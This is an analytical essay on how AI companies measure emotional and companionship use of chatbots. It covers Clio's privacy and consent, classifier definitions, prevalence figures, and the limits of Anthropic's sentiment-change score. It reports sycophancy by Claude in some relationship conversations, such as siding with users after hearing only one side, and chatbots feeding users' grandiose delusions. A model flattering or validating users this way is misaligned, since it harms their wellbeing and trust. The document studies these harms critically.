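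Some affective use could still fall under the safety rules. A lonely person who has a sexual relationship with Claude through role-play is breaking Anthropic's usage policy, so a safety run could flag those conversations and authorised staff could then read them. When research results reveal rule-breaking, Anthropic shares the aggregated data with its Safeguards team, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026). That data doesn't identify accounts, but it could prompt the team to start a safety run on the same subject. The privacy of a research run therefore depends on Anthropic's settings and access rules, since the company can also run the tool without those protections.

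### The case for analysing intimate chats without asking

Companies do not ask users for specific permission before including their conversations about grief or love in an aggregate study. The case for this practice, which Tamkin and colleagues make most fully, depends on the premises that the knowledge is valuable and hard to get otherwise, that the analysis exposes nobody, that users have accepted terms that allow it, and that openness can preserve their trust.

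The easiest premise to accept is that the knowledge is valuable, since a company that never examines emotional conversations is unlikely to notice if its product makes some users worse off. But the public benefits only if companies look for such harms and publish what they find. Tamkin and colleagues reply that Anthropic published its findings on common uses even though competitors could benefit. Anthropic has since released the aggregate data from its three outside studies.

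Even a system that passes the leakage tests can threaten group privacy, because aggregate results can reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any member. Clio does not support analysis by location, but it can compare languages, and Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elder care. That finding is harmless, but the same method could show that speakers of a small minority language discuss suicide unusually often. Employers or officials might then treat all speakers of that language with suspicion. Differential privacy would not prevent this, because it hides each person's contribution while preserving facts about the group.

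Anthropic considers it a privacy harm if results reveal something about a small, identifiable group, such as one local religious congregation. It does not count patterns among large numbers of anonymous users, since the purpose of the research is to find them, and it leaves other concerns about groups to be handled when each study is designed and approved. This line is reasonable for most topics, but for stigmatised conditions it leaves a lot to the judgment of the people approving the study, and people with those conditions have no guaranteed say.

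Consent is the weakest part of the case. Anthropic's privacy policy permits analysis of aggregated and anonymised conversations, so users have accepted it in a legal sense. But someone who writes to Claude after a bereavement wants comfort or advice. Research is a different purpose, and enforcement is even further from what that person had in mind. Anthropic responds that it describes these uses in its policies and on its help page, but this informs only people who read them. It used stronger consent for METR's study of coding, sampling only consumers who had opted in to letting the company use their data to improve its models. It does not report this condition for the Stanford and Oxford studies of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. Some organisations also have agreements that exclude their conversations from Clio.

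Mehta recommends letting people opt out of such analysis. This would respect more users' wishes, but could distort the results where they matter most. Suppose 5% of all users opted out, but half of those with signs of a crisis did. The measured prevalence of crisis would fall by almost half, and analysts could not detect the drop's cause from the remaining conversations. A company could reduce the problem by publishing how many people opt out, although it would still not know why they did.

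Losing users' trust would be a practical problem as well as a moral one. Mehta warns that people may stop asking chatbots about domestic violence, addiction or mental illness if they fear that their questions could appear in published analyses, even in aggregate. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find Clio invasive. They reply that publishing the method is better than using it in secret, and say they changed parts of it after consulting civil society groups, for instance by testing more languages. Neither paper measures whether users confide less when they know about such analysis. A company could test this by showing a prominent notice to a random group of users and comparing how often they and other users then raised sensitive subjects.

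## What counts as an affective conversation

A company that can analyse conversations without reading them still has to decide which ones to count. For its June 2025 study of affective use, Anthropic counted only personal exchanges in which people engage directly with Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) prints the classifier's instructions, which describe six categories:

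- Interpersonal advice: guidance on relationships, communication and social skills.
- Coaching: personal growth and building on strengths, where nothing is clinically wrong.
- Psychotherapy or counselling: help in coping with distressing emotions, habits of thought or personal problems, clinical or not.
- Companionship: seeking friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or an emotional connection from Claude or a character it plays.
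- Romantic roleplay: acting out affection or love, such as dating.
- Sexual roleplay: acting out scenes with detailed descriptions of sexual acts.

The classifier could pick several categories for one conversation, or "other" if none fitted. In every category except sexual roleplay, most conversations also counted as advice.

Classifying a conversation as affective doesn't imply harm. The category includes both someone rehearsing a difficult talk with a sister and someone who has stopped seeing friends in order to talk to Claude. Anthropic excluded delusions and extreme patterns of use from the study.

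### From 4.5 million conversations to 131,484

Anthropic randomly sampled 4,459,238 conversations from Free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai, dated 6 to 18 April 2025. It first used a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as a cover letter, a translation or a short story, and removed them. In a pilot on public chats, many conversations that seemed affective had been requests for content such as advertisements for coaching businesses, which use the vocabulary of emotional support but otherwise have little in common with it.

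Haiku then assigned the categories, and Anthropic kept roleplay conversations only if the user had sent at least four messages. That left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample, which includes the content-creation chats. If those chats made up a third of the sample (Anthropic gives no figure), affective conversations would be about 4.4% of the rest.

Companionship and all roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the sample, or fewer than about 22,300 conversations. Romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1%. Anthropic attributes that low figure to Claude's training, which discourages such roleplay. The four-message rule probably lowers it further, because a user who asks Claude to be a girlfriend, gets a refusal and leaves usually sends only one or two messages. The figure therefore mainly reflects roleplay that continued after the first request, and is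 a poor measure of how many people tried to start it.

Classification errors matter more in categories this small. The romantic roleplay category included a cluster about managing romantic relationships, and the companionship category included a similar one. Anthropic thought both might belong under advice. The classifier also ignored attachments, so if a user uploaded a screenshot of a partner's messages, it considered only what the user typed about the screenshot.

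Anthropic checked whether a few heavy users dominated the results and found at most 1.15 conversations per user in any category, so a handful of people did not produce most of the sample. Anthropic acknowledges that there could still be heavy users, since a random sample may include only one of a person's many conversations.

### Topics and pushback

People who wanted interpersonal advice were often at a turning point, such as a career change or relationship trouble. Coaching ranged from job-search strategy to questions about existence and consciousness. People seeking companionship described persistent loneliness, existential dread and difficulty forming connections. In conversations with 50 or more user messages, people worked through trauma and workplace conflicts, discussed AI consciousness and collaborated on creative projects. Anthropic noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations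 occasionally turned into companionship, though the user hadn't come for that.

The counselling category included users dealing with anxiety, chronic symptoms or stress at work, but also users who wanted clinical documents and assessment materials, presumably therapists doing paperwork. The classifier's instructions exclude conversations about counselling, such as case summaries. Some requests for such paperwork evidently got through both the content-creation filter and that exclusion, so the 2.9% includes conversations in which the user had no emotional need.

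Anthropic also had the model judge whether Claude pushed back against, or refused, something the user said or requested. Claude did so in fewer than 10% of the coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations. In coaching, it was usually responding to a request for dangerous weight-loss advice. In counselling, it pushed back when people said they intended to harm themselves, or when they asked for a diagnosis or professional therapy, which it cannot provide.

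Anthropic offers two readings of the low rate. People may find it easier to raise a stigmatised subject when they don't expect judgement, but they may also get used to endless sympathy that friends and relatives rarely give. The rate doesn't show which is right, because each conversation gets a single yes or no label. Declining to diagnose someone counts the same as challenging a harmful belief. Nobody measured how often there was anything to challenge, and someone preparing for a job interview, for example, may give Claude no reason to object.

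### Conversations near the border

Suppose someone wants help with a letter to a father they haven't spoken to in ten years. Anthropic's instructions don't count help with a personal letter to a friend as content creation, so this conversation should pass the first filter. But they also classify composing comforting messages for others as "other". The conversation probably counts as affective if the user talks about the father and how to approach him, but may not if the user mostly wants help with the wording.

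Anthropic treats dream interpretation as a search for information, so a conversation in which someone asks what a recurring dream about a dead brother means will probably not count as affective. It treats medical questions the same way, even when the person is frightened. A man who finds a lump in his neck may type only "painless lump neck causes", and neither a classifier nor a human reader could tell from those words that he is afraid.

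Microsoft's data on its Copilot chatbot suggest that this case could be common. In *Health Check*, Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah analysed more than half a million health conversations from January 2026. Questions about emotions and wellbeing rose from 3.4% of health questions in the daytime to 5.2% at night, and questions about understanding symptoms also became more common. They suggest that people ask Copilot when they cannot easily reach a clinician, a friend or a relative. They would have counted the man with the lump under symptoms, not emotions.

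Fiction is the clearest gap in what gets counted. If a widow asks Claude for a story about a woman emptying her husband's wardrobe, Anthropic's first filter would probably remove the conversation, because its instructions class non-interactive stories as content creation. The conversation might count as affective if she also talked about her own husband between drafts.

The classifier labels a conversation by what it is mainly about. Of the three invented users in the account of Clio, the nurse's conversation would almost certainly count as affective, but the student's and the retired man's probably would not.

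### What the coverage check found

To see how much the six categories missed, Anthropic took another 116,015 conversations, none of them content creation, and had the model judge separately whether each was emotionally significant to the user. Of the emotionally significant conversations, 86% fell into at least one affective category. The clusters with the most disagreement between the two labels often involved medical information, dream interpretation and poetry analysis, all of which Anthropic had excluded on purpose.

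Anthropic doesn't report how many conversations were emotionally significant, but the 86% still limits how many the count could have missed. If that figure holds for the main sample, the missing 14% equals at most about a sixth of the number of affective conversations, and adding them would raise the 2.9% to no more than about 3.4%.

This is reassuring, with two reservations. The question about emotional significance lists relationship problems, personal growth, emotional support and sexual or emotional roleplay, which are nearly the same as the categories, and the same model answered both questions, so some of the agreement comes from the shared wording. Anthropic also removed content creation before the check, so the widow's story could not have appeared among the 14%. The check measures only how well the categories cover the conversations left after that first filter, which may have removed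 some of the most emotional writing on the platform.

### Personal guidance in 2026

For its study of March and April 2026, Anthropic instead counted conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Typical questions start with "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?". It excluded requests for facts or general opinions. Among about 639,000 conversations, one per user, the classifier found 37,657 requests for guidance, or roughly 6%.

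Anthropic assigned each conversation to its most prominent subject. Health and wellness made up 27%, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The rest concerned personal development, law, parenting, ethics or spirituality, except for about 2% that fit none of the nine subjects. People asked about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt, and some told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not get or afford a professional. In 22% of cases they mentioned another source of help, such as family or a website.

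The 2025 figure of 2.9% and the 2026 figure of 6% do not show that emotional use of Claude doubled in a year, partly because they are based on different definitions. Someone who chats to Claude every evening for company counts toward the 2025 figure, but may be missing from the 2026 figure because they never ask what to do. Relationship guidance alone was about 0.7% of the 2026 sample, and it would be just as misleading to compare that with 2.9%, which would suggest a steep fall.

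The sampling also differs. In 2025 every sampled conversation counted, but in 2026 Anthropic kept only one per user, which gives occasional users more weight. For example, if a programmer has nine conversations about code and another user has one about whether to move house, guidance makes up 10% of their conversations but 50% of a sample with one conversation per user. If occasional users are more likely than programmers to ask for guidance, the 2026 method would give a higher figure even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

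Anthropic also labelled the conversations with different models (Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026), and Claude's users may have changed in the meantime. Emotional use may well have risen, but to find out, Anthropic would need to sample conversations from both years in the same way and label them with the same model and instructions.

### ChatGPT and Copilot

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures for ChatGPT in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one user message from each, and weighted the results to represent all messages. A model labeled each message with one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. "Relationships and personal reflection" made up 1.9% of messages, and "games and role play" 0.4%.

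Neither label matches an Anthropic category. The examples of relationships and personal reflection include "Im feeling worried", but also a question about what to do for a tenth wedding anniversary. The examples of games and role play include word games and a request that ChatGPT act as an "AI girlfriend". Tips for reducing stress are classified as health, and a request in French for help with a letter to the user's father as personal writing, so the estranged father's letter would be missing from the 1.9%.

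Labelling one message at a time also splits up conversations. Over one evening, a woman going through a divorce might say she is miserable, ask for a reply to her husband's email and then ask how to change a lock. Chatterji and colleagues could count any of those messages, each under a different label, whereas Anthropic would probably count the whole evening as one affective conversation.

The 1.9% figure is probably somewhat low even by its own definition. In a test on public chats, the classifier applied the self-expression labels less often than human raters did. The sample also leaves out minors, deleted conversations and users who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. People may be especially likely to delete a conversation or opt out if they have written about something intimate, though the paper doesn't test this.

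Chatterji and colleagues also sorted the same messages by what the user wanted, and got a much larger number. They classed 11% as "expressing", meaning that the user wanted neither information nor a task done. OpenAI says these messages usually involve personal reflection, exploration and play. But "thanks, that worked" also fits the definition, so the 11% is no better as a measure of emotional use.

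OpenAI has continued the series under the name Signals, and the latest edition, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages up to September 2026. Signals uses broad topics, which OpenAI (2026) described when it introduced the series in February. One of them, "self-expression", combines relationships with greetings, small talk and role play, so a change in its total would not show whether more people were writing about their feelings.

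A category's share of messages can also fall while its volume grows. Writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, but total messages grew more than fivefold over that year, so the number of writing messages more than tripled. The share of emotional messages could likewise fall while more people send them.

Microsoft has published no comparable percentage. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025 but reported only rankings. Technology was the top topic, followed by work and careers, then health and fitness. Mental health falls under a separate topic, "personal growth and wellness". Neither that topic nor relationships made the overall top five. Emotional support falls under an intent called "advice", which ranked second of eleven but also covers feedback and brainstorming.

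On phones, health was the top topic at every hour, and the most common combination was health with searching for information. People searched the web for symptoms long before they had chatbots, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues go beyond their data when they take health's top ranking as a sign that people treat Copilot as a confidant.

The highest figure for companionship comes from the donated ChatGPT histories in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. ChatGPT acted as an adviser in 47.6% of turns, an assistant in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%. These shares add up to almost 100%, so nearly every turn was placed in one of the three roles, and friendly exchanges that were neither advice nor tasks were presumably counted as companionship. In audio conversations, the companion share was 35.2%.

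| Source | What it counts | Product and period | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Affective conversations | Claude.ai Free and Pro, April 2025 | All sampled conversations | 2.9% |
| Anthropic | Requests for personal guidance | Claude.ai, March–April 2026 | One conversation per user | about 6% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Relationships and personal reflection | ChatGPT consumer plans, May 2024–June 2025 | Messages | 1.9% |
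| Chatterji and colleagues | Expressing | Same sample | Messages | 11% |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | ChatGPT as a companion | Donated histories, published 2026 | Turns | 14.2% |
| Tolmachev and colleagues | Emotions and wellbeing | Copilot, January 2026 | Health questions only | 3.4% to 5.2% |

The table leaves out OpenAI's internal figure of 15% for life advice because the press account of it gives too little of the definition to show where it belongs.

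### Is companionship rare?

Journalists and commentators have mostly taken the low figures as good news, but a share of messages cannot establish how users regard a chatbot. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* inferred from Anthropic's results that AI companionship was not about to fully replace human companionship. A United Nations University article cited the 1.9% figure in calling it a myth that AI is becoming our therapist and companion, and concluded that most users treat ChatGPT as a tool and not a friend. That may be true, but a user who sends 98 messages about recipes and two about loneliness also fits the 1.9% closely, and may care far more about the two on loneliness.

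Reporting has also erred by counting too much use as affective. When OpenAI's data showed work-related use of consumer ChatGPT declining, Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) considered what would follow if people were using it as a "buddy rather than a coworker". Non-work use was already 73% of messages in June 2025, but most of it was for things such as homework, shopping and recipes.

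Even a small share of ChatGPT's traffic is a lot of messages, which is the usual reply to the reassuring reading. People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and the 1.9% about feelings or relationships comes to about 50 million. By August 2026, more than 1 billion people were using it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). But the number of messages doesn't show how many people sent them. The 50 million messages would come from 5 million people if each sent ten a day, or from 500,000 if each sent a hundred.

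Shares of conversations have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 users each have 100 conversations a month, and 0.5% of all those conversations are for companionship. Those 500 conversations could come from 500 people who each tried it once, or from five people who use the chatbot for nothing else. According to a University of Michigan article, Anthropic's 6% amounted to tens of thousands of people. That is about right for the sample, because Anthropic kept one conversation per user, but the number across all of Claude's users must be larger, and the study doesn't estimate it.

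The evidence supports the narrower claim that companionship was a small part of what adults did with Claude in text in 2025. It is weak evidence about other products, because Claude's training discourages romantic roleplay and Anthropic warns that platforms built for companionship may show very different patterns. The figures for ChatGPT, a much larger product, also suggest that companionship is a small part of use, although the donated histories suggest that voice is different.

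Even an accurate share of affective conversations doesn't measure how much of a person's time they take up, which matters for assessing harm. Anthropic counts each conversation once, so someone who sends Claude 200 messages in one night because they have nobody else to talk to adds as much to the total as someone who asks a single cooking question.

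## Change of sentiment within a conversation

Anthropic's June 2025 study compared the sentiment of users' messages, meaning their positive or negative tone, at the start and end of conversations. It was looking for evidence of whether affective conversations leave people better or worse off, which counting them doesn't show. Users typically ended slightly more positively than they began, and Anthropic took this to suggest that Claude "doesn't reinforce or amplify negative patterns".

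### How the score works

The analysis covered coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice conversations with at least six user messages. Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the sentiment of the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale from "very negative" (−1) through "neutral" (0) to "very positive" (+1). The change in sentiment is the score for the last three messages minus the score for the first three.

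Suppose the nurse from the earlier example opens by writing that eight months in Leeds have been lonely and miserable. The model rates the first three messages "negative", or −0.5. At the end, the nurse writes that chatting to Claude is lovely, that staying in sounds much nicer than dinner, and that the text to the colleague is perfect. The model rates these "positive", or +0.5, so the change is

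$$0.5 - (-0.5) = +1$$

This counts as a large improvement, although the nurse has just cancelled an evening with a colleague. The score also ignores the fourteen or so user messages in between and everything Claude wrote. (The example treats each group of three messages as one block. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the model rated them together or singly.)

The average change was small and positive. An average could hide two groups, one improving and one getting steadily worse, so Anthropic also published the distribution. It had a single peak near zero, with no change the most common result, and leaned slightly towards improvement.

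To get from these results to the conclusion about Claude, one has to accept four premises:

- The model reads users' tone equally well at both ends of a conversation.
- Users' tone reflects how they feel.
- Talking to Claude caused the change in tone.
- If Claude were reinforcing something harmful, users would write more negatively, and the published results would show it.

### Accuracy on film reviews and tweets

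Anthropic tested the sentiment classifier on 1,000 examples from each of three public datasets. It correctly classified 92.4% of the IMDB film reviews and 84.1% of the SST-2 examples, which also come from film reviews. Both datasets have only positive and negative labels, so Anthropic counted "neutral" answers as positive. On TweetEval, whose tweets can also be labeled neutral, the classifier's accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 73.4% for the best published system.

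Anthropic's researchers reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that most came from a difference in definition. The datasets are labeled by what the writer thinks of the subject, whereas Anthropic's classifier is prompted to judge only the tone of the language. A gleeful attack on a terrible film, for example, is negative by the datasets' definition but arguably positive by Anthropic's. The percentages may therefore understate how well the classifier judges tone, but they are weak evidence that it does so well in private conversations, which rarely read like film reviews.

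Rating errors may be more common at the start of a conversation, where people tend to describe their problem. If the model sometimes rates a calm account of a divorce as negative because of its subject, the opening scores will be too low and the measured improvement too large. Random errors that are equally common at the start and the end matter less, because they cancel out in an average over thousands of conversations.

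A direct check would have people rate opening and closing messages without knowing which is which. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this in a small trial of chatbots that teach mindfulness skills. Two people rated the first and last user messages from 34 sessions, and their ratings agreed with the sentiment model on the direction of change in 82% of sessions. The trial used a different model from Anthropic's, so the result supports the general approach more than Anthropic's classifier.

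### Tone and mood

In the same trial, sentiment rose much more than self-reported mood. Students used their assigned program for 30 days and picked an emoji for their mood before and after each practice. With the specially designed chatbot, sentiment rose by an average of 4.28 points on a 10-point scale between the first and last message, while mood rose by only 0.61 points on a scale of the same length. With a general-purpose chatbot, the figures were 1.59 and 0.14. The difference between the chatbots was statistically significant for sentiment but not for mood. However, with 13 or 14 students in each group and only five emojis, Ye and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect on mood.

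*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger support for the link. In the study, 334 adults discussed set topics, such as gratitude or depression, with a chatbot based on GPT-4 and then rated their happiness. People who wrote more positively were happier afterwards. A statistical model fitted to these conversations also predicted the average happiness of people in a separate group who had written journal entries instead, with a correlation of 0.47. Tone is evidently related to mood, but this analysis compared it with happiness after a conversation, not with the change in happiness during it.

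Evidence from therapy suggests that tone reflects differences in symptoms between people better than changes in one person's symptoms. Vartiainen, Hull and Nook (2026), in *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes*, applied 13 sentiment measures to messages from 6,229 clients of the text-therapy service Talkspace. Clients who wrote more positively than others had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, with standardised coefficients between −0.18 and −0.40. Changes in a client's language were much more weakly linked to that client's symptoms, with coefficients no stronger than −0.09. Anthropic's score depends on changes within one person's language, though over minutes instead of weeks.

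Of the 13 measures, eight showed clients' language becoming more positive, four showed no clear change and one showed it becoming less positive. The measure most like Anthropic's used the language model Llama 3.1 and showed no clear change, even though the clients' average symptom score had dropped from 22 to 15 out of 45.

Other correlations are similarly modest. *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration* reports a correlation of −0.31 between the sentiment of clients' language in a therapy session and their scores on a distress questionnaire. *Sentiment Matters* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.199 between a language model's sentiment scores and users' own ratings for 200 conversations with the assistant of a shared self-driving vehicle. One suggested reason is that a single bad moment, such as a refused request, affected how users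 rated the whole conversation.

### Why conversations might end more positively anyway

People usually explain a problem before they discuss what to do about it. Anthropic notes in a footnote that users may sound negative when they present a problem and more neutral when they discuss it later. For example, someone who starts with "my sister hasn't spoken to me since the funeral" and ends with "OK, I'll ring her on Sunday" has moved from negative to neutral. The same shift would probably occur if they talked to a sensible friend, or to a chatbot that gave mediocre advice.

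Extreme scores also tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean. Imagine a woman whose tone varies from day to day around −0.5, and who writes to Claude only when it falls to −1. Her tone will probably rise again whatever Claude writes. Because people seek support when they feel bad, more conversations start from an unusually low point than an unusually high one, so the rises and falls don't cancel out in the average. The scale adds to the average rise, because someone who starts at −1 cannot score lower.

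Heffner and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Users' sentiment rose during conversations on seven topics, including depression and hurt feelings, and fell on five, including gratitude and a perfect day. Heffner and colleagues favour another explanation, that users gradually adopted the chatbot's tone. The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases, and its previous message predicted the user's tone best on negative topics. An experiment in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* is consistent with this explanation, since people wrote more positively to a version of a model that wrote more positively.

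Participants in the Heffner experiment also reported being happier after chatting than others did after journaling, especially on negative topics, so the chatbot probably improved their mood for a while. A more cheerful tone alone would not show this, because people can copy a chatbot's tone without feeling cheerful.

Even a real improvement in mood can come from bad advice. In its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships. In some of these, Claude agreed that the other person was wrong after hearing only the user's side. If a man arrives furious with his wife and leaves feeling vindicated, the conversation will probably score as an improvement. If he hears that he may have been unfair, he could well end the conversation upset. A company that trained its model to raise this score would risk training it to flatter. Anthropic warns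 that what people want to hear in the moment may harm their long-term well-being.

Some of the least satisfied users are probably missing, because the six-message rule excludes conversations in which someone in distress gets a useless answer and leaves after two messages. Early departures can be common. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) analysed only completed conversations with a symptom-checking chatbot, which were 54% of those started. Heffner and colleagues also excluded 48 of their 382 chatbot participants for either not finishing all three conversations or giving the same happiness rating every time.

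### When the score rises with the danger

Anthropic's prompt tells the model to ignore the subject of a message and rate only the feeling it expresses. For example, the model should rate "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive. This rule measures tone consistently, but if a user began in despair and ended by writing that sentence, the ratings would show improvement, while a crisis worker who read the conversation would be alarmed.

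Relatives of people who died by suicide describe similar changes. For *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide*, Hofmann and Wagner (2023) interviewed 15 women who had lost a male relative or partner. The men had often seemed more relaxed and in a better mood in their last days, and their families had thought they were recovering. In *Gender differences in suicide-related communication of young suicide victims*, people who had known the victims recalled that 13 of the victims had seemed more relaxed or happy, from a day to several weeks before their deaths. The systematic review *Signs of current suicidality in men* lists calmness and relief among the signs before an attempt, and the prompt lists "relief" and "peace" as positive indicators.

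These accounts are retrospective and come from small samples without comparison groups. Most people who become calmer during a conversation are simply calmer, but the score treats them the same as the exceptions because the prompt removes the information that would distinguish them.

Delusions can raise the score more. A user might arrive worried about losing his job and, 200 messages later, be overjoyed because he believes he has discovered a new law of physics. His score might go from −0.5 to +1, which would put him among the most improved users in the dataset. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm collected by a support group. Of the 102 that described delusions, 57% involved grandiose beliefs and 34% persecutory ones. The reports were voluntary, so the percentages may not hold for delusions in general,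 but elation is clearly common in the cases that reach the support group.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots encouraged this feeling. In the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Anthropic's study left out delusions, so its finding about "negative patterns" covers sadness and anger and shouldn't reassure anyone about harms that feel good at the time.

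### What the average hides

Some harms do make people write more negatively, but a small number of severe cases would barely affect the average. Suppose that 0.15% of conversations fall by 1.5 points, for example from "positive" to "very negative", and the rest rise by an average of 0.05. The overall mean is

$$0.9985 \times 0.05 + 0.0015 \times (-1.5) \approx +0.048$$

Without the drops in sentiment, the average change would be +0.05. If 150 conversations in a sample of 100,000 ended in despair, they could lower the average by about 0.002.

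The chart of the full distribution is better evidence, and it makes a large group of deteriorating users unlikely, but a small group would be hard to see on it. If the tallest bar stood for 40% of conversations and was 10 centimetres high, a bar for 0.15% would be less than half a millimetre high. Publishing the exact number of large falls in sentiment would help only if someone checked them, because classifier errors could easily produce a few hundred false ones.

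Average sentiment can improve while more users become negative, as happened with the symptom checker. Marecka and colleagues had a language model label users' attitude to the tool, first from the opening exchanges and then from the whole conversation. Positive labels rose from 1.3% to 18.7% of conversations, and negative ones from 1.7% to 7.7%. If positive counts as +1 and negative as −1, the average rose from about 0 to +0.11 even though the negative share more than quadrupled. However, the labels describe users' opinions of the tool rather than their moods, and users have more chances to express an opinion in a whole conversation than in its opening.

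### A narrower claim and a better test

Anthropic did not present the score as a measure of well-being. It describes the classifier as a "comparative indicator" of emotional shifts within conversations, and says the analysis captured expressed language, not emotional states. Anthropic also says it cannot claim lasting benefits and has not studied whether positive conversations lead to dependency.

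This answers most objections to the number itself. If users' language had commonly become much darker as they talked to Claude, the study would probably have detected it. The score could also help a company compare two versions of a model on similar conversations, provided the company measured flattery separately. But the reply doesn't justify the stronger statement, listed among the study's key findings, that the results suggest Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. That is a claim about Claude's effect on people, so it needs evidence about how people felt and what would have happened without Claude.

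A better study would ask consenting users about their mood before and after a conversation, and again some days later. Randomly assigning them to different versions of the chatbot, such as one that challenges people more, would separate the chatbot's effects from how conversations about a problem usually go. The researchers would also need to follow up with people who left early. In its 2026 study, Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude, which would provide some of this evidence.

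The text analysis could improve too. Vartiainen and colleagues got more consistent results within individual clients from measures that scored positive and negative language separately. A person can become both more hopeful and more frightened, and the two changes may cancel out on a single scale. Morrin and colleagues call for safety tests that follow how a person's use develops. Among reports that gave a duration, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months, so a score that resets with each conversation could miss a slow decline. Researchers would also have to label topic as well as tone, since a calm message about death would score as positive on any scale of tone.

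## Emotional reliance, companionship and crisis as labels

Researchers cannot tell a pleasant chat from a dangerous one by tone alone, so they also use classifiers that detect particular conditions. Companionship, emotional reliance and crisis matter most for emotional harm, and a person can experience any one of them without the other two.

Companionship, one of Anthropic's six affective categories, includes seeking friendship or relief from loneliness. A lonely widower might chat to Claude about football most evenings, enjoy it and still see his daughter on Sundays. He fits this category, but nothing about his case suggests harm.

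Emotional reliance, as OpenAI uses the term, interferes with the person's relationships, well-being or obligations. A woman who has stopped seeing her friends to talk to ChatGPT fits this definition, but a classifier can only use what she types. If she spends her evenings inventing a fantasy kingdom with ChatGPT and never mentions her friends, her conversations contain no evidence that she has stopped seeing them.

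Crisis means urgent danger. OpenAI has one category for suicide and self-harm and another for psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. Someone who has used ChatGPT only for spreadsheets and then writes that they don't expect to be alive tomorrow is in crisis without being attached to the chatbot. Timing matters because a person who describes a suicide attempt from ten years ago may be in no danger now. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) includes timing labels in a set of 600 test examples that clinicians annotated for seven kinds of crisis.

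OpenAI also defines suicide risk differently for users and for messages. Its figure for users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while its figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

Researchers disagree about where companionship becomes reliance. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define emotional reliance as how far a person turns to an AI for emotional support, and don't consider it harmful in itself. When it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy, they call it "overreliance", which is close to what OpenAI calls "emotional reliance". They listed 14 signs of overreliance and found at least one in 63% of 114 conversations from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika.

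However, 62% of the instances they found involved sharing one's private life or treating the AI as a genuine companion, and the widower might well do both. Only five conversations contained a statement that the user didn't need to talk to other people. The 63% therefore mostly measures companionship, even though the study presents it as a rate of behaviour related to overreliance.

### How EmoClassifiers works

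EmoClassifiersV1, the set of 25 classifiers OpenAI built for its 2025 study, works in two stages. First, five classifiers label the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. Phang and colleagues linked each of the other 20, narrower classifiers to one or more of these five. In the second stage, a narrower classifier runs only if at least one of its linked labels is positive. Otherwise its result counts as a no. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content.

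Twelve of the narrower classifiers apply to the user's messages, six to the assistant's messages and two to an exchange between user and assistant. The user classifiers include "Seeking Support", "Fear of Addiction" and "Prefer Chatbot". The assistant classifiers include "Pet Name" and "Sentience", which flags messages in which the chatbot claims to be sentient. One of the exchange classifiers covers relationship titles such as "girlfriend".

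The nurse in the earlier example told Claude that talking to it was easier than talking to people. The "Prefer Chatbot" prompt lists an almost identical sentence as an indicator. The conversation would probably also get the loneliness label, so the classifier would run and detect the remark. The retired man said he talks to Claude instead of phoning his son, but he said it during a long conversation about model railway software. If the first stage detects nothing emotional in that conversation, the "Prefer Chatbot" classifier won't run on it.

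The narrower labels describe cues, none of which amounts to reliance. "Distress from Unavailability" is supposed to indicate dependency, but its prompt includes frustration when the chatbot fails to serve the user's purpose. It could flag a student who is frustrated that essay feedback won't load just before a deadline. None of the published prompts covers suicidal intent or psychosis, so a user in immediate danger might be labelled only as vulnerable.

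### One match in a long conversation

When the narrower classifiers run on each message separately, a single match marks the whole conversation, so long conversations collect more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of messages, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly marks a conversation of $n$ messages is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, the chance of at least one false flag is about 5% in a conversation of five messages and 63% in one of 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so a rule that labels a whole conversation emotional because of one flagged message can make them look more emotional than they are.

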